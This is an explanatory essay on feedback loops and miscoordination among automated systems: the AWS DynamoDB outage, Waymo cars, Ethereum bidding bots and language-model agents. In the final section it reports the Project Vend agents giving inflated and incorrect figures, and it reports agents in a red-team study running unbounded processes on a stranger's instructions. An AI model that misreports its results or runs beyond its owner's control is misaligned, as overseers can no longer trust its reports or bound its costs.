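Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations. Many of its own services also use one of these databases, DynamoDB. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia, one of the geographical regions into which AWS divides its equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause in unusual detail.

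A program that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. The DNS record for that name lists the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests. The record has to change whenever a machine fails or AWS adds capacity. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, so AWS uses two kinds of program to keep them up to date.

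The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor puts the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies of it in separate groups of data centres, so that the others could carry on if one failed. The copies worked independently, so they could apply different plans at the same time.

AWS had precautions against this. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It also changed each address record in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of their plans in one record.

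The failure involved two of the three Enactors, here called A and B. The plan numbers are invented, but the order of events is the one AWS gives:

1. A picks up plan 100, confirms that the last plan applied was 99, and starts working through the addresses.
2. A runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several of its updates.
3. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches number 140. B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every address.
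4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes any plan much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, A gets to DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. A's check was correct when A made it, but is now out of date.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is 40 generations old. DynamoDB's main address now depends on that plan, so all the numerical addresses behind the name disappear.

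Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program gets to a step first. If A had reached the main address a little earlier, B would have replaced plan 100 with plan 140, and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that was no longer in use. AWS does not say what slowed A down.

Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the Enactors could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it.

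Either of two small changes would probably have prevented the empty record. If A had compared the plan numbers again within the transaction that changed the address, it would have found plan 140 in place and left it there. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, DynamoDB would have kept old addresses, many of which might still have worked.

### From the missing address to a day of failures

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
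|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappeared |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures reconnected some internal services |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the records |
| 2:40 a.m. | The last customers could connect again, as old copies of the record expired |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers began restarting the system that manages AWS's physical servers |
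| 5:30 a.m. | Some customers' load balancers began to have connection errors |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off an automatic safeguard in the load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual servers were starting normally again |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's stated end of the event |

For almost three hours, programs that relied on the regional address could not make new connections to DynamoDB. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, although the copies no longer matched the data in Virginia. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

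For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide also could not use one common type of login to run queries on Redshift, another AWS database, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in the Virginia region.

Most of the day's disruption came after engineers had fixed the original error by restoring the addresses. By then, other systems had built up work they could not finish.

### A queue that kept itself full

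EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, which run on shared physical machines. A management program holds a lease on every physical machine and has to check each one's state every few minutes. These checks use the DynamoDB database, so while it was unreachable, they failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

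When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management program tried to renew the leases. It went into what AWS calls "congestive collapse" because there were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the program can handle 1,000 attempts a minute, and attempts expire after five minutes but still have to be processed. The program clears a queue of 4,000 in four minutes, before any attempt expires. With a queue of 20,000, the first 5,000 attempts succeed and the other 15,000 expire. The expired attempts take 15 minutes to clear, so new attempts waiting behind them expire too. The program is then working at full speed but no longer renewing any leases.

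This was a feedback loop, since the long queue delayed the attempts and the delays made the queue longer. Restoring DynamoDB could not stop the loop, because it could now continue without the original fault. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and its engineers tried several measures before one worked. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit new work and restart some of the machines running the management program. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

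The hypothetical ticket agencies in the first section overloaded a booking server in much the same way, by repeating unanswered requests. The agencies were competitors, but here one company owned the whole system.

### Health checks that removed working servers

Another backlog caused the next problem. New virtual servers could now start, but AWS was slow to send them the network settings they needed to communicate. Its load-balancing service has a separate system that tests the machines involved and, if one fails, removes it from DNS. This system brought new virtual servers into use before their network settings were ready, so some healthy machines failed its tests.

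A failed test took a machine out of service, and the next successful test put it back. The alternating results increased the load on the testing system and slowed it down. The delays then triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that redirects traffic away from a whole group of data centres. Some applications were left with too little capacity to handle their connections.

AWS says that the alternating results overloaded the testing system. It does not say whether the delayed tests then produced more alternating results, which would have completed the loop. This seems likely, but the description also fits a one-way chain from faulty tests to lost capacity.

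At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. This automatic safeguard was doing the damage, whereas in the flash crash an automatic stop in the E-mini market probably helped to break the loop. A failed test is usually good evidence of a broken machine, and heavy trading is usually good evidence of many buyers, but in both incidents the signal became unreliable just when programs were reacting to it most strongly.

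The faulty tests also affected Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' code on demand. From 7:04 a.m. they caused some of the virtual servers behind Lambda to shut down while replacements were hard to start. Redshift had a similar problem. Its software tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired but could not start new machines, which left some customers' databases unusable. The last of these databases recovered at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

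AWS announced different repairs for different kinds of failure. For the race condition, it turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error and add protection against applying a wrong plan. For the later problems, it planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove after failed tests, and to use the length of the queue to control how much new work enters the system that distributes network settings. Correcting the timing error removes the trigger, while the other changes are meant to keep a problem from growing when something eventually goes wrong again.

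Only those later problems need a loop to explain them. The programs deleted the address through a sequence of steps that did not repeat, so there was no disturbance to grow and no loop gain to reduce. The deletion lasted because the programs could not recover from it. Slower reactions can calm many loops, but they would not reliably have helped here, because the accident began with one slow Enactor.

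### The four questions

The goals that matter in both incidents are the companies' own. The Enactors had no goals beyond their rules by Kenton and colleagues' test, because they would have applied and deleted plans in the same way whatever happened to DynamoDB's customers. A Waymo car might count as an agent when it drives, because its software chooses between manoeuvres by their predicted results. But its horn evidently followed a fixed rule, since the cars kept honking at other cars for weeks when the warning served no purpose.

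Those goals were the same for all the programs, though a company can still give its programs tasks that work against each other. One Enactor was applying a plan while another was deleting it, and the load balancers' tests removed machines that customers needed. The Wikipedia bots Mathbot and FrescoBot also had opposing tasks. But a single company can decide which task matters more without negotiating, and AWS plainly preferred an outdated address to none.

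Waymo's interests differed from those of the people living beside its lot. The noise mostly affected the residents, and the company had less reason to fix it quickly before Tung's livestream attracted attention. If Waymo had cared more about their sleep, it might have tested the horn in a crowded lot first. These differing interests could explain why the problem reached the residents and how long it lasted, but the residents played no part in the exchanges between the cars.

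A better outcome was available in both cases. The cars could have parked just as safely in silence, and DynamoDB could have kept its address. But requiring that a better outcome was available excludes almost nothing when the programs have one owner, because the owner would rather have avoided any malfunction. "Miscoordination" can therefore cover almost any fault involving two of a company's programs, just as the broad definition of "conflict" covers almost any accident that harms two rivals.

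Different goals would not have prevented either failure if the rules had stayed the same. Even if AWS had valued DynamoDB's reliability ten times as highly, A would still have applied plan 100 just before B's clean-up deleted it. The cars would have honked just as often if the lot's owner had cared more about quiet.

Both incidents are therefore miscoordination by definition. The label is useful in practice because we can infer from it that the owner can make the repair alone. Waymo could update its whole fleet and AWS could switch off its programs worldwide, whereas the owners in the dispute over Mathbot's lists had to negotiate a settlement. But Waymo's engineers could not infer from the label what to change, and their first attempt was wrong.

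### Compared with choosing a side of the road

Driving on the left works if everybody does it, and so does driving on the right. Accidents happen when some drivers follow one convention and some the other. The language models in the driving experiment blocked the ambulance by following different conventions.

The honking cars had no such disagreement. They all had the same rule, so agreeing on a common one could not have helped. The rule worked better with human drivers, who don't have it, than between two of the cars, so the cars needed to treat one another differently from other traffic.

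The Enactors also shared a convention that the newest plan takes precedence. Both followed it, A by checking before it started and B by deleting old plans afterwards. But A's check and its change to the address were separate steps, and B could do a lot between them.

A standoff at a junction is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two Waymo cars facing each other, apparently both trying to turn, while traffic built up behind one of them until one turned right. If each car was waiting for the other, they had failed to coordinate on which should go first, even though either order would have worked.

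Identical programs are prone to this kind of problem. If two cars are in matching positions and follow the same rule, both wait or both go, so they need something to tell them apart. The car with the lower serial number could go first, or the cars could use chance. If each car chose every second, with even odds, whether to go or wait, there would be a 50% chance each time that exactly one would go, and the standoff would take two seconds on average to resolve. Identical behavior is only a possible explanation of the Miami standoff, since the video shows only the cars' movements and Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

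A better-documented standoff, with a different cause, took place in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. Three empty Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street and kept residents from driving out. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company says two of them had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third was coming the other way and seems to have stopped when it detected them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). A Waymo employee came to deal with them.

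An expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* blamed excessive caution and said that each vehicle "acts independently to stay safe". That may explain why the third car stopped, but the first two had already touched, so caution alone does not explain the blockage. The contact also shows that two Waymo cars can misjudge the space between them, which is a reason not to turn off all warnings between them without a better replacement.

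Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. That is plausible for the honking cars and for the Miami cars, which could have signaled to each other which would go first. It is less clear that better communication would have helped the Enactors. B could have sent A a message that plan 140 was in place, but A might have received it too late, or read it and then been delayed again before acting. To be safe, A would have had to check the plan and change the address in a single step that B could not interrupt.

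## Bidding bots on Ethereum: a loop with real opposition

Unlike Waymo's cars and AWS's programs, the trading bots on Ethereum had rivals. In one contest in 2018, two bots raised their bids more than 300-fold in 14 seconds. The bids climbed much as the textbook's price had, but this time the owners' goals explain much of the rise.

### How fees decided who went first

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update together, with no company in charge. Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments in its own currency, ether (ETH), and runs programs called smart contracts. A transaction is a signed instruction to make a payment or run one of these programs. It takes effect when somebody adds it to the ledger in a batch called a block. In 2018 a new block appeared about every 15 seconds, and pending transactions waited in a queue that anyone could read.

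Miners, the people who added blocks, chose which transactions to include and in what order. Each sender offered a price per unit of computation, or gas, and miners generally took the highest offers first. Senders state gas prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether (ETH), so a transaction that uses 100,000 units of gas at 50 gwei costs 0.005 ETH.

Transaction order mattered most on decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts for trading digital tokens. If one person offers to buy a token for more than another is asking, a bot can buy from the seller and sell to the buyer in a single transaction, which takes effect only if both trades succeed. The bot whose transaction runs first takes the whole profit. The next transaction fails because the offers are gone, but its sender still pays for the computation it used. A bot that saw a rival's transaction in the queue therefore had good reason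 to bid a higher price to have its own processed first, and the rival then had the same reason to raise its bid.

### Eighty-five bids in 14 seconds

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called these contests priority gas auctions in *Flash Boys 2.0*. The ledger keeps only the bids that miners accept, so the researchers set up six monitoring computers in different places and for nine months recorded bids as they spread through the network.

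Their main example dates from 15 November 2018. Somebody had offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ETH and sell them for 0.93 ETH, a gain of 0.79 ETH. Two bots competed for it, making 42 and 43 bids. These are the ten bids that Daian and colleagues published:

| Seconds from the start | First bot's bid (gwei) | Second bot's bid (gwei) |
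|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (failed) |
| 13.383 | 5,834.77 | |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | | 7,701.08 |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

Each new bid replaced the same bot's previous one, so a miner could accept only one bid from each bot. The miner who added the block had apparently settled its contents after about five seconds, but both bots kept bidding for another eight because they had not yet received news of the block. The first bot won, paid a fee of 0.015 ETH and kept about 0.77 ETH. The second bot's transaction failed and cost its owner 0.0045 ETH.

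The published bids fit two simple rules. The second bot's published bids match a series that starts at 25 gwei and rises 15% each time, reaching 8,856 gwei at the 43rd bid. After its opening bid, each of the first bot's published bids is 0.2% above a bid in that series. The prices fit two explanations of why the second bot kept raising its bid. It may have done so each time its rival passed it, which would make this a feedback loop like the booksellers', but with growth of 15% every 0.3 seconds instead of 27% a day. Or it may have been following a timetable, in which case only the first bot was reacting to the other.

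At about 7,000 gwei, the fee would have used up the entire prize, yet both bots went higher. Bidding higher can make sense when losers also pay. Suppose the second bot would have needed as much gas as the first to complete the trade. Its owner would have lost 0.26 ETH if it had stopped at 7,701 gwei and lost, but only 0.21 ETH if it had raised its bid to 8,856 gwei and won. Economists call this a dollar auction, after a game in which people can end up paying more than a dollar for a dollar. In this case, both owners avoided such losses because the miner made its choice early.

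Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had made at least $6 million from trades of this kind by early 2019. They counted only trades that were certain to gain in every token involved, and only on some exchanges, so the full market was larger. Most of these opportunities attracted just one bot.

### Two bidding strategies and a possible truce

Repeated bidding made sense because the next block could come at any moment, so each bot had reason to stay ahead all the time. If the deadline had been fixed, both bots could have waited until just before it and sent one bid each.

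Daian and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between two bidders, each of whom sees the other's bids after a short delay. They studied two strategies they had seen bots use. A blind raiser increases its bid on a fixed schedule and ignores its rival. A counterbidder waits until its rival is ahead, then bids just enough to pass it, and gives up when winning would cost more than losing.

Counterbidding works well for a bot with a fast connection, but a slow bot can do better by ignoring its rival's bids, which it sees too late to use. Suppose a blind raiser bids every tenth of a second and its rival sees each bid three-tenths of a second late. By the time the rival beats one bid, the blind raiser has already made higher ones.

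In the model, the bidders can also both gain by keeping their bids low. They take turns raising their bids by the smallest amount the network accepts, so each is ahead about half the time and has a fair chance of winning cheaply. If one bids too early or too high, the other immediately bids enough to wipe out the profit for both.

This threat works because a bot gains little by cheating. Daian and colleagues estimated that a turn lasted 0.4 seconds and that a bot could respond within about 0.1 seconds. Blocks arrive every 15 seconds on average, so a block has less than a 1% chance of arriving before the punishment. At these speeds, taking turns is an equilibrium even if the bots' owners never agreed to it and don't know who their rivals are.

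It is less clear whether real bots did this. Over time, their typical raises settled at 12.5%, the minimum that the most common Ethereum software would accept, and at 15%. Daian and colleagues took this as a sign of movement towards cooperation, though they did not claim it was complete. But a counterbidder designed only to win while paying as little as possible would also make small raises. Winners in contested auctions kept most of the prize on average, which also suggests restraint, but the winner in the Free Coin auction kept 98% of it only because the block closed early.

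If the bots were holding back their bids, the result was closer to collusion than to conflict. Bidders who keep prices down do so at the expense of the seller, in this case the miners. The miners had done nothing to create the opportunity, so how much their loss matters depends on whether they had a good claim to the money.

### What the rivalry explains

The bots in the Free Coin auction seem to have followed fixed rules, so the goals that matter are their owners'. Each owner wanted the whole 0.79 ETH, and the exchange could pay it to only one of them. The owners had opposite preferences about who should win but shared an interest in low fees, so the setting was mixed-motive.

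Those goals had no further influence during the 14 seconds, but over a longer period the owners adjusted to results, as the crews on the overfished lake do. They made their bots faster and reduced the gas each trade used, and some bots that fell behind left the market. One person who owned both bots would have had no reason to run the second. The rivalry therefore explains why the owners wrote these rules and kept improving them.

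The booksellers' programs also responded to each other's prices, but each increase made a sale less likely for both sellers. On Ethereum, raising a bid served the bot owner's aim for most of the auction. For example, going from 134 to 154 gwei would have added about 0.002 ETH to the cost of winning 0.79 ETH. The bookseller profnath could end the price spiral once it noticed the problem, but a bot owner who stopped raising bids would have left the prize to the rival.

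The owners could have agreed privately to send one bid and share the profit. Daian and colleagues thought this might explain some of the opportunities that had only one bidder, but an agreement would require owners to give up their anonymity and trust a competitor.

### Who bore the costs

The bidders paid the fees to the miner, so the fees alone do not make the outcome Pareto-inefficient. The clearest waste was the failed transaction, which used block space and computing time without achieving anything. The network also relayed 83 bids that no miner used, and the bots' owners spent money on speed mainly to beat one another.

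If the owners had drawn lots instead, and the winner had paid the miner the 0.02 ETH that the two bots paid in total, the miner would have received the same income and had room for another transaction. Each owner could also have expected the same profit as in the auction, if the bots were equally likely to win it. The auction was therefore inefficient, but the loss was much smaller than the fees. As on the lake, the better outcome was hard to reach because an owner who lost the draw could still gain by bidding.

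The bidding also harmed users who took no part in it. *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, the founding statement of Flashbots, an organisation set up to reduce this kind of harm, said that the bidding congested both the network and the blocks.

Daian and colleagues were more worried about the security of the ledger. One block contained a trade that earned a bot 101.6 ETH, while the standard reward for adding a block was 3 ETH. A miner could gain more by replacing such a block and taking the trade than by honestly adding the next block. If miners did this often, nobody could be sure that a recorded payment would stay on the ledger.

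### Sealed bids

Flashbots, whose organisers included Daian, proposed a sealed-bid auction in which bots would send their bids privately to miners. This removes the loop, because a bot cannot respond to a bid it cannot see. The winner pays what it bid and the losers pay nothing, as *Time to Bribe* (2023) explains, so the auction also removes the dollar-auction trap.

*A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) found that within eight months, miners using the system controlled about 99.9% of Ethereum's mining power. The largest miners earned more than twice as much as before, while everyone else's share of the profits shrank.

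Daian and colleagues' model suggests why bidders might do worse when bids are sealed. Rivals who see each other's bids can keep them low, because each can punish the other for breaking the pattern. With sealed bids, each bidder fears losing by a tiny margin and offers nearly the whole prize. Rivalry can therefore cost the owners more without a loop than with one, even though it wastes less of everyone else's capacity. The evidence on bids is mixed, however. The 2024 survey *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* cites experiments in which sealed bids were lower on average.

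The change can improve efficiency without reducing the sellers' income. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024) modelled auctions with varying protection against fees for failed transactions, and found that more protection increased the auction's revenue and made better use of block space. But a change that raises revenue at the bidders' expense isn't a Pareto improvement, even if it helps other users.

Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, and specialist firms called builders now assemble most blocks and run the auctions. Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) studied bot traffic from September 2023 to July 2025 in *There Will Be Spam*. Of nearly 1.7 million successful bot trades on Ethereum, only about 1.2% passed through the public queue. About 72% of the bot transactions they counted in Ethereum's blocks succeeded, because the auctions filter out most losing bids before they reach the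 ledger.

### Bots that search by trial and error

Much of the contest has moved to cheaper networks built on Ethereum, such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum. These networks process transactions themselves and periodically record the results on Ethereum. Each has a single operator that orders transactions and keeps the queue private, so bots cannot see pending trades. Many instead send a stream of transactions that check for a profitable trade when they run and do nothing if there is none.

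On Base, Pahari and colleagues counted 716 million bot transactions that did nothing except pay a fee, and 14.5 million that succeeded, a success rate of 2%. On Optimism the rate was 4.8%. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* estimates that bots looking for price gaps used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only 7% on Arbitrum. According to *When Priority Fails* (2025), bots on such networks rarely pay extra for priority and instead compete through speed and repeated attempts. The owners' interests are as opposed as before, but their bots no longer need to respond to one another's bids.

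In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) explain the volume with a model in which anyone can send such transactions. To use invented numbers, suppose one attempt will win $1, each attempt costs a cent, and all have an equal chance. With 20 attempts, each is worth 5 cents on average, so sending more is profitable. Owners keep adding attempts until there are 100, at which point they together spend $1 to win $1. A single owner of all the bots would send far fewer.

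The figures from Pahari and colleagues partly fit this prediction. Bots that relied entirely on trial and error to exploit price gaps lost a combined 31 ETH on Optimism and 28 ETH on Base, which is close to zero for about 10 million successful trades. But better methods were still profitable. Bots that did some of the calculation in advance made a combined profit of 107 ETH on Optimism and 1,437 ETH on Base.

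The bots also harm other users. According to Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, bots consumed almost all the capacity Base added between November 2024 and February 2025. Flashbots has an interest in this argument, since it proposes a new auction as the remedy. Wang and colleagues estimate that bots consumed about half of the capacity added through early 2025. Several Base data providers ended free access because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

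Since April 2025, Arbitrum has auctioned temporary use of an express lane in an attempt to replace the race for speed. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) associates the change with fewer repeated submissions. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) is more critical, because the share of all transactions that failed fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%, and 30% of those in the express lane still failed. The auction may have brought a small improvement.

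Base instead made every attempt more expensive by introducing a minimum gas price in December 2025, which it then raised in steps. Wang and colleagues found that bot traffic fell by 40% after the first step and 55% after the second, while other traffic grew. Bot traffic rose again after the next two steps, perhaps because volatile prices created more opportunities. But from March to June 2026, the bots' share of gas was mostly below 10%.

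Base was willing to discourage paying customers, which suggests that it too preferred less of this traffic. Because the bots were near break-even and other users were paying for the congestion, the case for calling the outcome Pareto-inefficient is stronger here than in the Free Coin auction. The response to the minimum price also supports an explanation based on goals. The bots' owners still wanted the same profits, but they made fewer attempts because fewer were worth making. A higher fee for each price change would not have made the booksellers' programs change prices less often unless someone had noticed the charges.

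## Language-model agents that keep each other going

Investigators inferred the goals of the programs in the earlier incidents from prices, trades, edit records and the owners' statements, because the programs could not describe their own aims. Agents built on language models receive instructions and write to one another in ordinary English, so their goals ought to be easier to find and the three failure modes easier to apply. In two incidents from 2025 and 2026, pairs of such agents kept exchanging messages for hours or days without any sign of disagreement.

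### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a language model ran a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, had lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, it got newer Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools, and a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as its manager.

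Cash's job was to press Claudius to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel. In one message, Cash praised the day's revenue of $408.75, set a quarterly target of $15,000, required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned margins below 50%.

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been messaging each other all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". The company published two messages from one such exchange. Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" in capitals, and Claudius replies with an "ultimate final confirmation" and a list of results, including a duration of 12 hours 47 minutes, growth from $0 to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents.

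These figures come from the agents and are unreliable. The shop only ever had machines in three cities on two continents. In the earlier message, Cash also gave the gap to the $15,000 target as $12,287.25, when it should have been $12,350.80 based on revenue so far of $2,649.20. The duration may be wrong too, although it fits the staff's description of whole nights.

Anthropic does not say what the conversations cost or how any particular one ended. It eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", meaning stronger instructions, but did not publish the new wording.

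### Nine days of replies

The other conversation was a deliberate test. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, a chat server and wide control over their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, used the same model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

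The idea came from a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone other than the agents' owner gave the instructions, in four attempts:

1. Ash was to keep checking for recently modified files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
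2. Ash was to write the time of each check into a file while monitoring that same file. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. Ash was to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
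4. Both agents were to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question.

The relay instruction produced a conversation that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. It began with a question about how agents coordinate. Ash and Flux then designed a coordination protocol and turned it into a reusable set of instructions. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

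Shapira and colleagues describe the conversation in some places as ongoing, but in another they say it ran for over a week before the owner intervened. In either account, neither agent ended it.

The cost was small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost 60 cents. The true bill would be higher if the total leaves out the earlier messages that each agent had to reread before replying, but it would probably still be small. The incident is worrying because a stranger had started the conversation at the owner's expense and nothing in the setup limited it.

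The experiment also does not show how often agents fall into such loops on their own. The researchers were looking for examples of what could go wrong, and the relay instruction required a reply to every message. When the same two agents talked without that instruction, they stopped within minutes.

### How a conversation sustains itself

A chat program typically runs an agent whenever a message arrives, and a language model that receives a message produces text. A person can leave "great work, thanks" unanswered, but an agent can stay silent only if its designers give it a way to return nothing. OpenClaw does this for its routine check-ins, which prompt the agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. If the agent finds nothing, it returns a fixed code that the software does not pass on.

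Without something similar in a conversation, even a farewell can prompt another reply. Claudius introduced its long reply to Cash as the "ultimate final response and conclusion", but the software delivered it to Cash as another message to answer.

Agents can also amplify each other's tone. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount an earlier finding by Anthropic that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns its partner's positive remarks in a slightly stronger form, which would make this a feedback loop with a gain above 1. The explanation is plausible for Claudius and Cash, which used the same underlying model, but Ko and Geiping say the phenomenon is still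 poorly understood.

This kind of loop can arise without instructions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, and gave them no task. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. Each read only the other's latest output, up to 50 tokens long, and continued it. The researchers started 50 conversations from different opening sentences, and 35 fell into repetition within 25 rounds. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and ended in a list of local places the writer liked to go, including the grocery store and the auto parts store.

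This is hard to attribute to anyone's aims. But the exchange between the models may not have been the whole cause, because Shapira and colleagues note from earlier research that a single language model can also get stuck repeating itself.

No agent in either incident had the task of ending the conversation. Cash had authority over Claudius, but its instructions were about pushing for results. Putting one agent in charge of a discussion may not be enough either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed group discussions between agents and classified 42.9% of them as "moderator or hierarchy failure". It found that the groups failed less because of isolated first errors than because they did not repair errors, check results or reach agreement properly.

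### What can be calculated

For the textbook, two multipliers gave the loop gain and predicted the price weeks ahead. In a conversation, one can do something similar for the number of messages. Suppose that each message gets a reply with probability *p*. The expected number of replies after the opening message is then

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the probability *p* that a message gets a reply is 0.9, the opening message leads to 9 replies on average, and if *p* is 0.99, it leads to 99. The relay instruction set *p* to 1, so the expected number of replies has no limit. If the messages in that conversation averaged 200 tokens (an invented figure), there were about 300 of them. Agents free to stop would have had an even chance of reaching 300 messages only if they left fewer than one message in 430 unanswered.

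Here *p* acts as the loop gain. In a larger group, the gain is *p* multiplied by the number of other agents that see each message. Message traffic among five agents in one channel can therefore keep growing if each agent answers more than a quarter of the messages it sees.

The content of the messages is much harder to predict. A language model's reply usually depends on the whole conversation so far, and partly on chance, so it can't be predicted by multiplying constants, as the booksellers' prices could. Researchers can still run many conversations and see how they end.

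Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar replies lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations tended to end in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which began commenting on the conversation itself as Haiku did, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

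Part of Ko and Geiping's numerical evidence that the models end in separate regions is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings, and treat a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But two models with the same spread and complete overlap would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths are better evidence, as are the repeated runs, which ended in similar places.

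### Failures in teams with a shared task

The two incidents may not be typical. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for common failures in seven frameworks that divide a task, such as writing software, among several language-model agents.

The annotators read 150 logs without a fixed list of failures in mind and named the problems as they found them. They then refined the definitions until people who labelled the same logs separately mostly agreed. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This gave 14 types of failure in three classes. A language model then applied the definitions to a larger collection of 1,642 logs, with these results:

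| Class | Share of failures | Types closest to the two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating completed steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%) |
| Checking and ending the task | 23.5% | Stopping too early (6.2%) |

Repeating steps and not recognising when to stop account for 28.1% of the failures, so agents carrying on for too long is a common problem even when they have a definite job. Cemri and colleagues put both under system design. Their second class covers problems such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification, although its name suggests agents with different goals.

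All the agents in a team have the same task, so nearly every failure in these logs that involved several agents would count as miscoordination under the three failure modes. That includes the opposite errors of stopping too early and too late. An engineer who wanted to repair the system would still need the 14 types.

Some of the failures may not depend on interaction, since one agent can repeat a step on its own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared workspace and a central program directing the agents. It argues that step repetition, as they define it, does not arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. Ash and Flux kept separate records and produced new material instead of repeating finished steps. They resemble the teams that failed to recognise when to stop, but nobody had given Ash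 and Flux a stopping point.

### Stated goals as evidence

The agents' messages did not reliably predict their actions. Cash told Claudius to "execute with discipline", and after Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each meant losing all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

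Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from the models' training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the same tendency affected both Claudius, which made the requests, and Cash, which approved them. The stated goal of discipline still had some effect, since discounts fell, but it does not explain the approvals.

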